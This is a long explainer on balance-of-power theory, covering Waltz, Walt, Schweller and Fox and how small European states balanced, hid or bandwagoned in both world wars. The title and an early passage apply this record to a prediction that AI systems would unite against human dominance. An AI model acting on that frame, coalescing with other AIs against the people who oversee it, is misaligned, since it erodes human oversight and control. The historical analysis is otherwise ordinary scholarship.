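# How often weaker states balance, hide or bandwagon, and what the record implies for AIs facing human dominance

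## The claim that weaker states unite against the strong

Balance-of-power theory is a family of ideas about how states respond when one of them becomes a potential hegemon, a state strong enough to dominate the others in its system. Its best-known claim is that the other states usually join forces to stop the potential hegemon. The idea is far older than the academic study of international relations. In 353 BC the orator Demosthenes urged Athens to protect the city of Megalopolis from Sparta, arguing that Athens was safest while Sparta and Thebes were both weak.

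Much foreign policy depends on whether weaker states unite against the strong. The political scientist Randall Schweller explained why in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). If states unite against a rising power, conquest brings little gain, and a great power that fights to defend distant commitments often drives the local states into an alliance against it. But if they tend to join the winner, one defeat leads to the next, and it can make sense to fight for places of little value in themselves. Schweller noted that scholars have mostly expected states to resist a rising power, while the people who run foreign policy have mostly expected them to follow it. Dean Acheson, then the American under secretary of state, warned the cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe. The count-duke of Olivares, chief minister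 of Spain, had made much the same forecast in 1635 about Milan, Flanders and Germany. Such remarks are good evidence of what leaders feared but poor evidence of what other states went on to do.

Some writers on artificial intelligence predict that AI systems with different goals would unite against human dominance, much as weaker states are supposed to unite against a dominant one. If weaker states have more often kept out of the way or sided with the strong, their history gives that prediction less support.

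### What a weaker state can do

The two options that theorists discuss most are resisting, which political scientists call balancing, and following, which they call bandwagoning. Historians and later theorists have added several others.

| Strategy | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing (external) | Resisting a stronger or more threatening state by allying with others against it | In 1689 England, the Dutch Republic and the Habsburg emperor joined in a Grand Alliance against Louis XIV of France. |
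| Balancing (internal) | Resisting such a state by arming oneself | The Soviet Union, facing an American monopoly of the atomic bomb, tested its own in 1949. |
| Bandwagoning | Siding with the stronger or more threatening state, for protection or for gain | Saxony fought Napoleon at Prussia's side in October 1806, lost, and by December had joined Napoleon's Confederation of the Rhine. |
| Hiding | Avoiding a threat through neutrality, isolation or withdrawal | Prussia made peace with revolutionary France in 1795 and kept out of the wars against it until 1806. |
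| Transcending | Trying to remove a threat through shared rules, law or institutions | Russia, which could not easily afford new artillery to match Austria-Hungary's, called the Hague conference of 1899 to propose limits on arms. |
| Seeking shelter | Accepting the protection of a stronger state or an institution in return for some loss of independence | Iceland, which has no army, agreed in 1951 to take in American troops and leave its defence to them. |
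| Buck-passing | Leaving the cost of resisting a threat to other states | For most of the 1930s Britain counted on the French army to hold Germany on land and planned to send only a small force. |
| Hedging | Keeping ties with rival powers so as not to commit to either | Singapore has let American forces use its bases since 1990, while China has become its largest trading partner. |

These strategies can be hard to tell apart. A state that sits out a war may be hiding, or it may be passing the buck, which means it expects someone else to do the fighting. Its outward behaviour can be the same in both cases.

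Bandwagoning is the hardest behavior to classify because scholars disagree about its motive. Stephen Walt, whose *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) is the standard statement of the view that balancing predominates, used the word for giving in to a threat. Schweller thought this too narrow. He argued that states balance to keep what they have but usually bandwagon to get something they want, so a state can bandwagon even when nobody is threatening it. Italy's attack on France in June 1940, when Germany was close to victory, fits that description. Schweller also wanted to count the choices of aggressive states along with those of their potential victims. With both changes, bandwagoning is far more common than Walt had suggested, though part of the difference comes from the definition rather than from any disagreement about the facts. The two motives are also hard to separate in real cases. Saxony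 gave in to its conqueror after a defeat, but its elector also gained a king's crown from the bargain.

### Waltz's argument

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the claim its most influential modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The book founded neorealism, the theory that the absence of a world government and the distribution of power shape how states behave.

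1. No government stands above states. Waltz called this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common ruler, which is compatible with long periods of peace. A state under attack has no police to call.
2. States want at least to survive. Some want a great deal more, up to ruling the world, but the argument needs only the minimum, since a state that no longer exists cannot pursue any other aim.
3. Each state must therefore provide for its own safety, by building up its strength or by finding allies.
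4. The stronger side is the greater danger. A state that helps the strongest power to win may find itself alone with that power afterwards, with nobody left to turn to.
5. So states that are free to choose join the weaker side. Their help is worth more there, and they are safer, provided that the coalition is strong enough to deter an attack or defeat one.

Waltz explained the fourth step by contrasting it with party politics. When several candidates compete to lead a party and one begins to look like the winner, the others' supporters tend to switch sides, because losing does not endanger them and the winner has jobs to hand out. The image of climbing on a bandwagon comes from this behavior. Among states, the winner gains power over the losers, so the others have reason to combine against a state that looks likely to win.

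Waltz held that balancing politics will appear under only two conditions: there is anarchy, and the units in it wish to survive. They need not trust or resemble one another, and none of them has to want a balance of power for its own sake. In *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, Christopher McCallion (2024) lists some of the odd partnerships that have resulted, between Catholics and Protestants, republics and monarchies, and capitalists and communists. McCallion adds that no state can be sure what another intends, so none can safely rely on another's goodwill. Defense Priorities has an interest in the theory being right, because it wants the United States to do less abroad, and that policy depends on other countries resisting their own local threats once American troops have gone.

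Most of the later disputes concern the two conditions in the fifth step. A state with a conqueror's army on its border may not be free to choose. And if no available coalition could hold off the strongest power, the wish to survive becomes a reason to submit or keep quiet rather than resist. Waltz's premises do not settle how often states are in that position. Even when resistance would benefit the threatened states as a group, each has a reason to leave it to the others, because all of them gain if the hegemon fails, including those that contributed nothing.

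Walt later argued that states balance against threat rather than power, combining against whichever state looks most dangerous, even if another is stronger. The historian Paul Schroeder denied that states had usually balanced against either.

### Three claims under one name

People who say that "the balance of power works" may mean that states try to balance, that balances of power form, or that no hegemony lasts. Each claim requires different evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false.

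The claim that states try to balance is about decisions, so testing it requires looking at what governments did when a dominant power appeared, including the governments that did nothing. The claim that balances of power result is about how strength is spread across the system, and a researcher could test it with figures on armies and economies alone. The claim that no hegemony lasts allows a hegemon to rise and rule for some time, as long as it eventually falls.

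States can try to balance and fail. Austria, Russia and Britain formed a coalition against Napoleon in 1805, and Napoleon broke it within months at Austerlitz. A balance can also arise without anyone seeking it, as when two states that each want supremacy arm against each other and end up evenly matched. A bid for hegemony may fail because of debt, revolt or distance, with little help from an opposing alliance.

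The usual evidence for the theory is a list of failed hegemons. McCallion's list has the Austrian and Spanish Habsburgs, France under the Bourbons and under Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars, all eventually ruined by coalitions. The list strongly supports the claim that no state has kept a lasting hegemony over modern Europe, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that states usually balance, because it leaves out what the coalition members had been doing earlier. Austria and Prussia both supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. By the autumn of 1813 both were fighting against him, and much of the Saxon contingent changed sides in the middle of the battle of Leipzig. The record from 1806 shows years of submission, neutrality and profitable collaboration, followed by a rush to the winning side after Napoleon had lost an army in Russia. A historian who looks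 only at 1813 misses those years and sees a grand balancing coalition.

Waltz insisted that the theory was about international outcomes and could not predict what a particular state would do on a particular occasion. Waltz expected balances to form again after each disruption, partly because states that neglect their defences suffer for it and the others learn to copy the successful. On this reading, a government that bandwagons is no more evidence against the theory than a badly run firm is against the economics of competitive markets.

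John Mearsheimer, another prominent realist, found this unconvincing. He argued in *Reckless States and Realism* that outcomes in international politics depend largely on what the great powers do, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour can hardly be relied on to predict the results. The objection has force because great powers are few. Firms in a competitive market are numerous enough for individual blunders to average out, but there have seldom been more than seven or eight great powers at once, and a blunder by one or two of them can decide who rules a continent. Waltz's distinction protects the theory from single counterexamples, but if most great powers failed to balance most of the time, it would be hard to see what was producing the balances.

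A weaker version of Waltz's theory keeps the mechanism but drops the outcomes Waltz predicted. States feel pressure to balance, but other pressures may outweigh it, and an equilibrium need not follow. Daniel Nexon discussed a version like this in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a 2009 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Nexon thought realists could not easily disown it without casting doubt on realism as a general account of world politics. Nexon also called for research on balancing to be separated from the dispute over realism, since theories with quite different starting points can explain why states balance. The weaker version is easier to defend than Waltz's but much less useful for prediction, because it does not specify when the pressure to balance will outweigh the others.

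Whether weaker states unite also depends on the kind of dominance they face. In a 2010 study covering five centuries, the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson argued that the theory's core propositions hold for the European system, and perhaps for some other continental systems, but not for the global system of sea powers. In their account, a leading sea power wants access to markets more than it wants its rivals' territory.

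### Great powers and small states

A great power is one of the few states in a system that can fight any other on roughly equal terms. Balance-of-power theories have mainly been about these states, with some reason. *The Role of Small Powers* (Sweijs, 2010) describes the prevailing view that great powers make the rules and fight the wars, while lesser powers have no substantial say.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dominant state has 50 units of strength, two other great powers have 35 and 25, and a small state has 5. If the two great powers combine, they have 60, which is enough whichever side the small state picks. If either stays out, the coalition falls short even with the small state's help. The result therefore depends on each great power's decision, while the small state's decision affects only what happens to the small state. It may as well choose the side that will treat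 it better. If there is a third great power with 35 units, any two of the three are enough to match the dominant state, so each can hope to stay out and leave the balancing to the other two.

Geography makes the problem worse. An army can overrun a small country before its allies arrive, while a great power can usually hold out long enough for help to matter. Small states may also have more to fear from a neighbour than from a distant hegemon, and the hegemon may be the only power able to restrain that neighbour. Weak states can still resist. McCallion cites Afghanistan, which has repeatedly outlasted far stronger invaders because its people cared more about the outcome than the invaders did. But the Afghans were resisting occupations already under way, and a government deciding whether to provoke one faces a different choice.

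Leading advocates of balancing accepted much of this. Walt expected weak states to be more likely than strong ones to bandwagon. In a passage Schweller quotes, Waltz wrote that the weak may hold back from asserting their claims because "it is simply not sensible to tangle with" the strong.

"Weak" can also describe a government's hold on its own country. Schweller reviews several scholars who argued in the early 1990s that this kind of weakness matters more. Deborah Larson assumed that leaders want above all to stay in power. For a shaky regime, siding with a threatening great power may end foreign-backed subversion, undercut rivals at home and bring economic aid. Steven David coined "omnibalancing" for leaders who weigh all the threats they face, foreign and domestic, and appease a hostile foreign power to deal with a more dangerous enemy, often a domestic one. Schweller thought that Walt's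 theory could accommodate most of these cases, since a state with feeble institutions counts as weak on both Walt's measures and Waltz's. That reply defends the theory by counting many countries as weak, and the theory expects weak states to balance less.

Small states greatly outnumber great powers, so a count that weights every state equally mostly reflects what small states did. A count of great powers alone leaves out most of the governments that had to decide how to respond. Denmark's neutrality in a European war is therefore weak evidence against the claim that great powers balance, and an alliance of four great powers against a fifth cannot establish that weaker states in general unite against the strong.

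## Small European states in the two world wars

Germany twice came close to dominating Europe in the first half of the twentieth century, and each time the smaller states around it had to decide whether to resist, follow or keep out of the way. Nearly all first tried to keep out of the way, but what happened to them next depended more on the great powers' war plans than on their own policies.

### 1914 to 1918

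Fifteen small or medium-sized European states, not counting microstates such as Monaco, faced the outbreak of war in 1914. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and Montenegro joined Serbia within days. The other thirteen stayed out for as long as they could. The Hague Convention of 1907 supported their neutrality by barring the warring powers from neutral territory, and it required neutrals to stop foreign troops from crossing it. In the table, the Entente is the alliance of Britain, France and Russia, and the Central Powers are Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners.

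| State | First choice | Later choice | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Fought Austria-Hungary's attack | Fought on from Greek soil after the retreat of 1915 | Occupation until 1918, then the core of Yugoslavia |
| Montenegro | Joined Serbia | Surrendered in January 1916 | Occupation, then absorption into Yugoslavia |
| Belgium | Neutrality | Resisted the German invasion | Mostly under occupation until 1918, then independent again |
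| Luxembourg | Neutrality | Protested but did not fight | German occupation until 1918, then independent again |
| Albania | Neutrality | None, as its government had collapsed | Occupation by several armies; independent again from 1920 |
| Bulgaria | Neutrality | Joined the Central Powers in September 1915 | Won Macedonia, then lost it with the war |
| Portugal | Stayed out but kept its British alliance | Seized German ships in 1916, and Germany declared war | On the winning side, with a tiny gain in Africa |
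| Romania | Neutrality | Joined the Entente in August 1916 | Mostly under occupation, then more than doubled in size |
| Greece | Neutrality | Joined the Entente in June 1917, under pressure | On the winning side |
| Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | Neutrality | Neutrality | No invasion |

Of the thirteen states that stayed out at first, six were still neutral at the end, three were invaded while neutral, and four took a side later. The historian Samuël Kruizinga (2016) concludes in *Neutrality*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the war, that lasting neutrality was the exception worldwide. Most neutral governments eventually decided that they could achieve their national aims only by fighting or by having a seat at the peace conference.

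Bulgaria wanted Macedonia, which it had lost to Serbia and Greece in 1913. *Bulgaria* (Hall, 2016) reports that its government was ready to fight for whichever side would guarantee the territory. The Entente could promise only part of it, and only after the war, because much of the land belonged to its ally Serbia. Germany and Austria-Hungary offered all of Serbian Macedonia at once, and the Ottoman Empire added a strip of land with the railway to Bulgaria's only Aegean port. By the summer of 1915 Germany was also winning in the east, and the Entente's landing at Gallipoli was failing. Bulgaria signed with Germany and Austria-Hungary on 6 September and attacked Serbia the next month. This is bandwagoning for profit in Schweller's sense, since neither side was threatening Bulgaria with conquest.

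Romania made a similar bargain with the other side. It had been a secret ally of Austria-Hungary and Germany since 1883, but in August 1914 its crown council chose neutrality despite the king's objections. Heppner and Gräf (2018), in *Romania*, describe two years of negotiation, ending in a convention of 17 August 1916 in which the Entente recognised Romania's claim to the parts of Austria-Hungary where Romanians were the majority. Romania declared war ten days later, after a Russian offensive had badly damaged the Austro-Hungarian army. By December the Central Powers held Bucharest. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government site, Romania made peace in May 1918 and re-entered the war on 10 November, one day before the fighting stopped in the west. Romania's timing and territorial demands look much more like Bulgaria's than those of a balancing state, although a list of alliances would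 show it balancing against Germany.

Portugal entered the First World War with almost no territory to gain and no promise of a reward. *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Portugal)* (Ribeiro de Meneses, 2014) explains that its leaders wanted to protect their African colonies and to stop being treated as a British dependency. When Britain announced in early 1916 that it would reserve its merchant ships for countries fighting Germany, the Portuguese government persuaded Britain to invoke their old alliance and ask for the German ships sheltering in Portuguese ports. Portugal seized the ships by surprise, and Germany declared war in March. The figures in NZHistory's *Republic of Portugal* add up to 7,214 military dead, most of them in Mozambique.

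Greece's prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, offered in 1914 to join the Entente if it would guarantee Greek territory. *Greece* (Hassiotis 2014) reports that the Entente declined because it did not want to alienate Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire, which were still neutral. King Constantine expected Germany to win and wanted to stay out of the war. The Entente landed troops in Greece anyway in October 1915, and in 1917 it forced the king to abdicate and brought the country into the war. Greek policy in 1914 would look like hiding to anyone who knew only that the country stayed neutral that year, even though its prime minister had tried to balance.

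### From the League back to neutrality

After 1918 many of the former neutrals tried what Schroeder called transcending. They joined the League of Nations, whose members promised to act together against an aggressor, and several neglected their armies. In autumn 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, a League member, and the League's sanctions did not stop it. In July 1936 Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland announced that they no longer felt bound to take part in sanctions automatically.

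Belgium's turn to neutrality was more consequential because it had been an ally of France since 1920. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, the zone along the Belgian and French borders that Germany had agreed to keep free of soldiers, and France did not respond with force. That October King Leopold III told his ministers that Belgium should follow a policy that was "exclusively and wholly Belgian". In April 1937 Britain and France released Belgium from its duty to help them but kept their own promise to defend it, and in October Germany promised to respect its territory. Belgium armed heavily, but it would not let French or British troops in before a German attack. It still refused in January 1940, after a German aircraft carrying part of the invasion plan crashed in Belgium.

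In the spring of 1939 Germany offered non-aggression pacts to the four Nordic states. Denmark, which borders Germany, signed on 31 May. Norway, Sweden and Finland declined, saying they did not feel threatened. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on the same morning in April 1940 and never invaded Sweden, so signing seems to have made little difference.

The neutrals might have formed an armed league, as neutrals often had in the eighteenth century, usually with a great power as patron. The historian Neville Wylie, in *European Neutrals and Non-Belligerents during the Second World War*, finds their failure to use their numbers striking. The Oslo group (the four Nordic states, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) made some effort to coordinate defence planning, but its members could not agree whether Germany or the Soviet Union was the greater danger. The Balkan entente of Romania, Yugoslavia,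 Turkey and Greece failed because Bulgaria refused to give up its territorial claims and because of fear of Turkish influence. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to sponsor a neutral bloc. Between 30 November 1939 and 10 May 1940, the Soviet Union invaded Finland, and Germany invaded five of the other six Oslo states.

### 1939 to 1945

According to Wylie, about twenty-two European states chose neutrality in 1939, including Italy, a great power that called itself "non-belligerent". The other twenty-one are listed below.

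| State | First choice | Later choice | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Neutrality | Resisted for eighteen days in May 1940 | German occupation |
| Netherlands | Neutrality | Resisted for five days in May 1940 | German occupation |
| Luxembourg | Neutrality | Did not fight | German occupation |
| Denmark | Neutrality and a pact with Germany | Gave in within hours in April 1940 | German occupation |
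| Norway | Neutrality | Resisted for two months from April 1940 | German occupation |
| Iceland | Neutrality | Protested at the British landing of May 1940, then cooperated | British and later American occupation |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Neutrality | Accepted Soviet bases in autumn 1939 | Soviet annexation in 1940 |
| Finland | Neutrality | Fought the Soviet Union alone, then beside Germany from 1941 | Lost territory but kept its independence |
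| Hungary | Kept out but leaned towards Germany | Joined the Tripartite Pact in November 1940 | German occupation in 1944, then Soviet |
| Romania | Neutrality with a British and French guarantee | Joined the pact in November 1940; changed sides in August 1944 | Soviet occupation |
| Bulgaria | Neutrality | Joined the pact in March 1941; changed sides in September 1944 | Soviet occupation |
| Yugoslavia | Neutrality | Joined the pact in March 1941; coup two days later | Invasion and partition in April 1941 |
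| Greece | Neutrality with a British guarantee | Fought Italy from October 1940 | German, Italian and Bulgarian occupation |
| Turkey | Alliance with Britain and France, but kept out | Declared war on Germany in February 1945 | No invasion |
| Sweden | Neutrality | Neutrality, with concessions to Germany | No invasion |
| Switzerland | Neutrality | Neutrality, with credit for Germany | No invasion |
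| Spain | Neutrality | Favoured Germany, then returned to neutrality | No invasion |
| Portugal | Neutrality | Let Britain use the Azores from 1943 | No invasion |
| Ireland | Neutrality | Neutrality, with quiet help for Britain | No invasion |

Five of the twenty-one states stayed out of the war to the end. A sixth, Turkey, entered in the last months, which Worley calls a token gesture in *How coherent a group were the European neutrals*, a study of British diplomacy. Eleven were attacked or occupied while still neutral: five by Germany in 1940, four by the Soviet Union, Greece by Italy, and Iceland by Britain. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria sided with Germany without Germany invading them first, and Yugoslavia did so for two days. None of the twenty-one went to war with Germany on its own initiative before August 1944, when Germany was plainly losing.

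The list starts in September 1939, so it omits Austria and Czechoslovakia, which Germany had already annexed and broken up respectively, and Albania, which Italy had taken. It also leaves out Poland and Slovakia. Poland had relied on alliances with France and Britain and was conquered within five weeks. Slovakia, a client state that Germany had created out of Czechoslovakia, joined the attack on Poland. If these two are included, twenty-one of twenty-three small and middling states initially stayed out of the war.

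### The Tripartite Pact

Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact in September 1940 and then pressed the states of south-eastern Europe to join. Hungary signed on 20 November. Germany had already helped it recover land from Czechoslovakia and Romania, and it hoped for more. Romania signed three days later for safety. Over the summer it had lost about a third of its territory to the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria, and its old protector, France, had fallen. It turned to Germany even though Germany had awarded northern Transylvania to Hungary. Bulgaria signed on 1 March 1941, when a German army was waiting to cross the Danube and Bulgaria had the prospect of gaining Greek and Yugoslav land. All three signatures count as bandwagoning, but Hungary acted from ambition, Romania from fear, and Bulgaria from a mixture of the two.

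Yugoslavia's regent, Prince Paul, resisted joining the Tripartite Pact until 25 March 1941, when his government signed on mild terms. Germany promised to respect Yugoslavia's borders and not to send troops across its territory. Two days later Serbian officers, encouraged by Britain, overthrew the regent as crowds cheered. Wylie treats Britain's part in the coup as the outstanding wartime case of covert action in a neutral country. The new government did not renounce the pact and tried to reassure Berlin, but Hitler ordered the destruction of Yugoslavia on the day of the coup. The attack began on 6 April with the bombing of Belgrade, and the Yugoslav army surrendered after eleven days. Other governments could hardly miss that Hungary and Bulgaria, which had signed the pact, took shares of Yugoslavia's territory after it wavered.

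### Why governments chose neutrality

Small states had little reason to believe that an ally could reach them in time. France abandoned its Czechoslovak ally at Munich in 1938. Britain and France declared war on Germany over Poland, but they mounted no serious offensive while the Germans overran it. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland, Sweden sent weapons and let volunteers go to fight, but it kept its army at home and refused passage to a British and French expedition.

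Openly preparing with one side could also bring on the attack that a government feared. From 1939 this danger came from the air as well. Wylie gives the example of Greece, which was trying to keep its distance from Germany in early 1941. British bombers on Greek airfields could now reach the Romanian oilfields that supplied the German army. After the bombing of Rotterdam and Belgrade, fear of the German air force made Portugal nervous about letting Britain into the Azores, and Turkey was still reluctant to fight in early 1944 for the same reason.

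Small states could pass the buck, leaving the fighting to Britain and France. Once those two had declared war, a small state's army could add only a little to the effort against Germany, while its people would suffer the full effects of an invasion. The sea and the British navy also protected Ireland from the German army, whether or not Ireland helped Britain. Buck-passing is hard to document because governments seldom wrote down that they were doing it, but it suited their circumstances.

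Neutrality also helped governments avoid conflict at home. Kruizinga notes that Spain stayed out of the First World War because neutrality was the least divisive course. According to Wylie, officials and businessmen in the Second World War were reluctant to give up trade with either side because they remembered the Depression and the unrest after 1918.

### Why it held for Sweden and Switzerland

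Of the six neutrals that came through the first war intact, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland also escaped the second, while Germany invaded Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway. All six had chosen neutrality both times, so that choice cannot explain the difference. Kruizinga's rule for the first war, that neutrality lasted only where both the country's own people and the warring powers saw more benefit in it than in the country joining the war, fits both wars.

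By 1914 the German general staff had dropped a plan to march through the Netherlands, partly because it wanted a neutral port to trade through. Britain and Germany were also unwilling to open a front so close to their main population centres. By 1939 aircraft had changed the calculation. Hitler told a military conference that May that Germany must seize the Dutch and Belgian air bases and ignore declarations of neutrality, according to *Switzerland, the Low Countries, and Scandinavia in The World in March 1939*. The Dutch army had stayed fully mobilised throughout the first war (Kruizinga, Moeyes and Klinkert 2014, *The Netherlands*) and mobilised again in 1939, but it could not make up for the change that aircraft had brought.

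Norway had a long Atlantic coast that both the British and German navies wanted. In winter, when the Baltic froze, Swedish iron ore reached Germany through the Norwegian port of Narvik. Britain began mining Norwegian waters on 8 April 1940, when the German invasion fleet was already at sea. Denmark lay on the way, and Wylie notes that Germany justified occupying it by a single airfield in the north of the country. Germany could buy Sweden's ore without invading, and once Norway had fallen no British force could easily reach the mines. Sweden then made concessions to stay safe. It let German soldiers travel by rail between Germany and occupied Norway, and in the summer of 1941 it let troops bound for the Russian campaign use its railways, as Military History Now's *Neutrality or Not?* (2017) describes.

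Switzerland controlled the Alpine rail tunnels between Germany and Italy and had prepared to blow them up. It also sold Germany machinery and lent it money. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Eric Golson puts Germany's unpaid balance with Switzerland at nearly 10.7 per cent of Swiss GDP in 1945. Britain's debt to Portugal was larger relative to the lender's economy, at 28.6 per cent of Portuguese GDP. Some neutral exports were hard to replace. British and German ball bearings failed far more often when made without Swedish steel. Promises also helped, as when Spain offered Germany 100,000 workers but never had as many as 10,000 there at once.

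Golson thinks that the four neutrals within easy reach of an invader (Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) would have lost a war against Britain or Germany, though only after serious fighting. Their military strength still made them harder to invade. Packard (1989), in *The European Neutrals in World War II*, found that all six lasting neutrals, including Turkey, had spent heavily on rearmament, but that how much this helped keep them out of the war varied by country. Rearmament is a form of internal balancing, so Switzerland in 1940 was both balancing and hiding, while its loans and exports helped Germany, the power it was arming against.

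### Fox and Rothstein on small powers

The American political scientist Annette Baker Fox, in *The Power of Small States* (1959), compared the wartime diplomacy of Turkey, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Spain. She concluded that a small state kept its freedom when it could convince each great power that coercion would do that power more harm than good. It did best when the great powers wanted conflicting things from it and each feared driving it to the other side. British rationing fits this. Wylie notes that after the summer of 1940 Britain let Spain, which might have joined Germany, stockpile two and a half months' worth of blockaded goods, but allowed the strictly neutral Swedes and Swiss only two months' worth.

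Fox also found that these states tended to yield to whichever side was stronger at the time, which added to that side's advantage. She called this "anti-balance of power" behaviour. Sweden, for example, granted Germany passage in 1940 and withdrew it in 1943, after the German defeats at Stalingrad and in North Africa. Waltz's argument implies the opposite pattern, although he made allowance for weak states. Fox's choice of cases probably makes small-state diplomacy look more effective than it was, because four of her five countries escaped occupation, whereas most of the neutrals of 1939 did not.

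Robert Rothstein, another American political scientist, defined a small power as a state that recognises it cannot provide for its security mainly from its own resources. In *Alliances and Small Powers* (1968), he advised such states to prefer an alliance containing several great and small powers, where no single patron could dominate them. If they had to choose between an alliance of small states and a single great-power patron, he generally favoured the small states, unless they faced an immediate threat. The Little Entente of Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, one of his cases, illustrates the exception. The three states formed it in 1920 and 1921 to contain Hungary, and it gave Czechoslovakia no military help against Germany in 1938.

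Rothstein argued in *Alignment, Nonalignment, and Small Powers* (1966) that a working balance among the great powers restricts what small states can achieve but protects their independence better than any other system. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, had written in 1939 that small states' neutrality was "essentially a function of the balance of power" (quoted in Archie Simpson's chapter of *Realism in Practice*, edited by Orsi, Avgustin and Nurnus, 2018). Belgium's history supports both arguments, since its neutrality lasted from 1839 until 1914 under a guarantee from rival powers. Scandinavia in 1940 fits these arguments less well. Norway fell partly because two rivals were competing for it, while Sweden survived with only one great power within reach. A balance across Europe can protect small states as a group and still increase the danger to those on the front line.

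### Whether neutrality paid

The main objection to neutrality is that it let Germany take its victims one at a time. In May 1940 Belgium had 22 divisions and the Netherlands about ten, while Germany assembled some 135 for the campaign. The Belgian and Dutch divisions would have been far more effective if they had planned and dug in with the French and British beforehand. Instead, the Allies had to rush their best troops into Belgium after the attack began, and the French commander sent an army from his reserve towards the Netherlands. The main German thrust came through the Ardennes behind them and cut them off. Wylie suggests that Britain and France may also have wasted a chance to win the neutrals over while the war was still confined to Europe.

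Joining an alliance early might not have saved these states, however, because small states that did have allies also fared badly. Serbia lost its whole territory in 1915, even though Britain and France landed troops to help it. Poland's allies sent it no troops. British, French and Polish troops reached Norway after the invasion and left within two months, and a British force sent to Greece in March 1941 was evacuating by the end of April. French soldiers held the line that broke at Sedan in May 1940, and a Belgian alliance would not have strengthened it unless the French had also changed their plans.

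Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. If the seven Oslo states had all committed themselves to Britain and France in 1938 or 1939, Germany would have faced a harder war. Any one of them acting alone would have gained little and drawn Germany's attention. Each government controlled only its own choice, so neutrality was usually defensible even where it ended in occupation. Paul Schroeder later cited such cases as evidence that hiding was a normal response to a threat. Finland stayed out of military alliances until it joined NATO in 2023, and Sweden did so until it joined in 2024.

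Siding with Germany was no safer in the long run. Hungary and Romania sent armies into the Soviet Union and lost hundreds of thousands of men, and both ended the war under Soviet occupation. So did Bulgaria, which had sent no army there. Turkey probably did best of all the states that had a real choice. It accepted promises from Britain and France in 1939, avoided keeping the ones it made in return, sold chromium to both sides, and declared war on Germany once the result was clear.

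## Walt's count of Middle East alliances, 1955 to 1979

Stephen Walt's study of Middle East alliances between 1955 and 1979 remains the best-known empirical support for the view that states usually balance. Most of the choices he studied came in peacetime, whereas the European neutrals of 1914 and 1939 had to choose a policy while great powers were going to war around them.

Walt (1985) first made the argument in the article *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*. He gave much the same reasons for balancing as Waltz, and warned that a state that joins a hegemon has to trust in "its continued benevolence". *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) added the evidence from the Middle East.

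### Threat rather than power

Walt disagreed with Waltz about what states balance against. If they always opposed the strongest power, the big coalitions of the twentieth century would be hard to explain. *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988) gives the figures. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia controlled 27.9 per cent of world industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States entered, the Allied share was 51.7 per cent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent about four and a half times as much on defence as Germany. In 1950 the United States produced roughly 40 per cent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, yet most of Western Europe had just allied with the United States.

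Walt's explanation was that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. He named four sources of threat:

- total power, such as population, industry and armed forces
- nearness, because it is easier to attack a neighbour than a distant country
- offensive capability, meaning the means to attack or subvert another state
- aggressive intentions, as other governments perceive them.

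During the Second World War, the Shah of Iran cited both proximity and intentions when he told American officials why he wanted the United States as an ally. He said it had no common frontier with Iran and no selfish aims there.

Walt gave no formula for combining the four sources of threat. He accepted that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, and replied that a balance of power is too. But a researcher can compare steel output or tank numbers without knowing who allied with whom, whereas the best evidence that a government felt threatened is often that it looked for allies. If the researcher infers the threat from the alliance, nearly every alliance will look like balancing. Walt guarded against this with two long chapters of diplomatic history that give separate evidence of whom each government feared, and the accuracy of his labels depends on those histories.

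### The alliances and the results

Walt defined an alliance as any formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation between two or more states. This includes ties without a defence treaty, such as the one between the United States and Israel. Walt listed the region's alliances in an appendix, and later writers usually give the totals as 36 alliances and 86 decisions by individual states to join one, or about 2.4 states per alliance.

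Counting decisions makes more sense than counting alliances, because partners can join the same alliance for opposite reasons. In 1955 Syria and Saudi Arabia sided with Egypt because they feared the Baghdad Pact, a treaty network that linked Iraq with Turkey, Iran, Pakistan and Britain. Jordan also sided with Egypt, but because Egypt had intimidated it. A small group of governments made many of the 86 decisions, often in response to one another, so the decisions are not independent pieces of evidence. The list also omits governments that met a threat by staying out of every alliance.

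Walt tested balancing and bandwagoning alongside three other explanations of why states ally. Slantchev (2001) reviews the reasoning and findings of *The Origins of Alliances* chapter by chapter.

| Explanation | Reasoning | What Walt found |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | States ally against the main threat. | Far more common than bandwagoning |
| Bandwagoning | States ally with the main threat. | Rare, and likelier for small states without useful allies |
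| Ideology | States with similar political systems or beliefs ally. | A modest link, clearest between the superpowers and their regional allies |
| Foreign aid | Aid signals good intentions, earns gratitude and makes the recipient dependent. | No independent effect; aid failed where the two sides' goals clashed |
| Political penetration | A state works on another's politics through sympathetic officials, lobbying or propaganda. | No independent effect; superpower attempts mostly backfired |

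The main result is lopsided enough that relabelling a few decisions would not reverse it. Exact percentages are much less reliable because they depend on judgements about whom a government feared most, some of which are close.

Walt found that some ideologies divide the people who share them. Pan-Arabism called on the Arab states to merge under one leader, which threatened every other ruler. Egypt and Syria united in 1958, and a military coup in Damascus ended the union in 1961. Egypt, Syria and Iraq agreed to unite in 1963, but the plan collapsed within months. The region's kings found it easier to cooperate, because monarchy did not require any of them to give up a throne.

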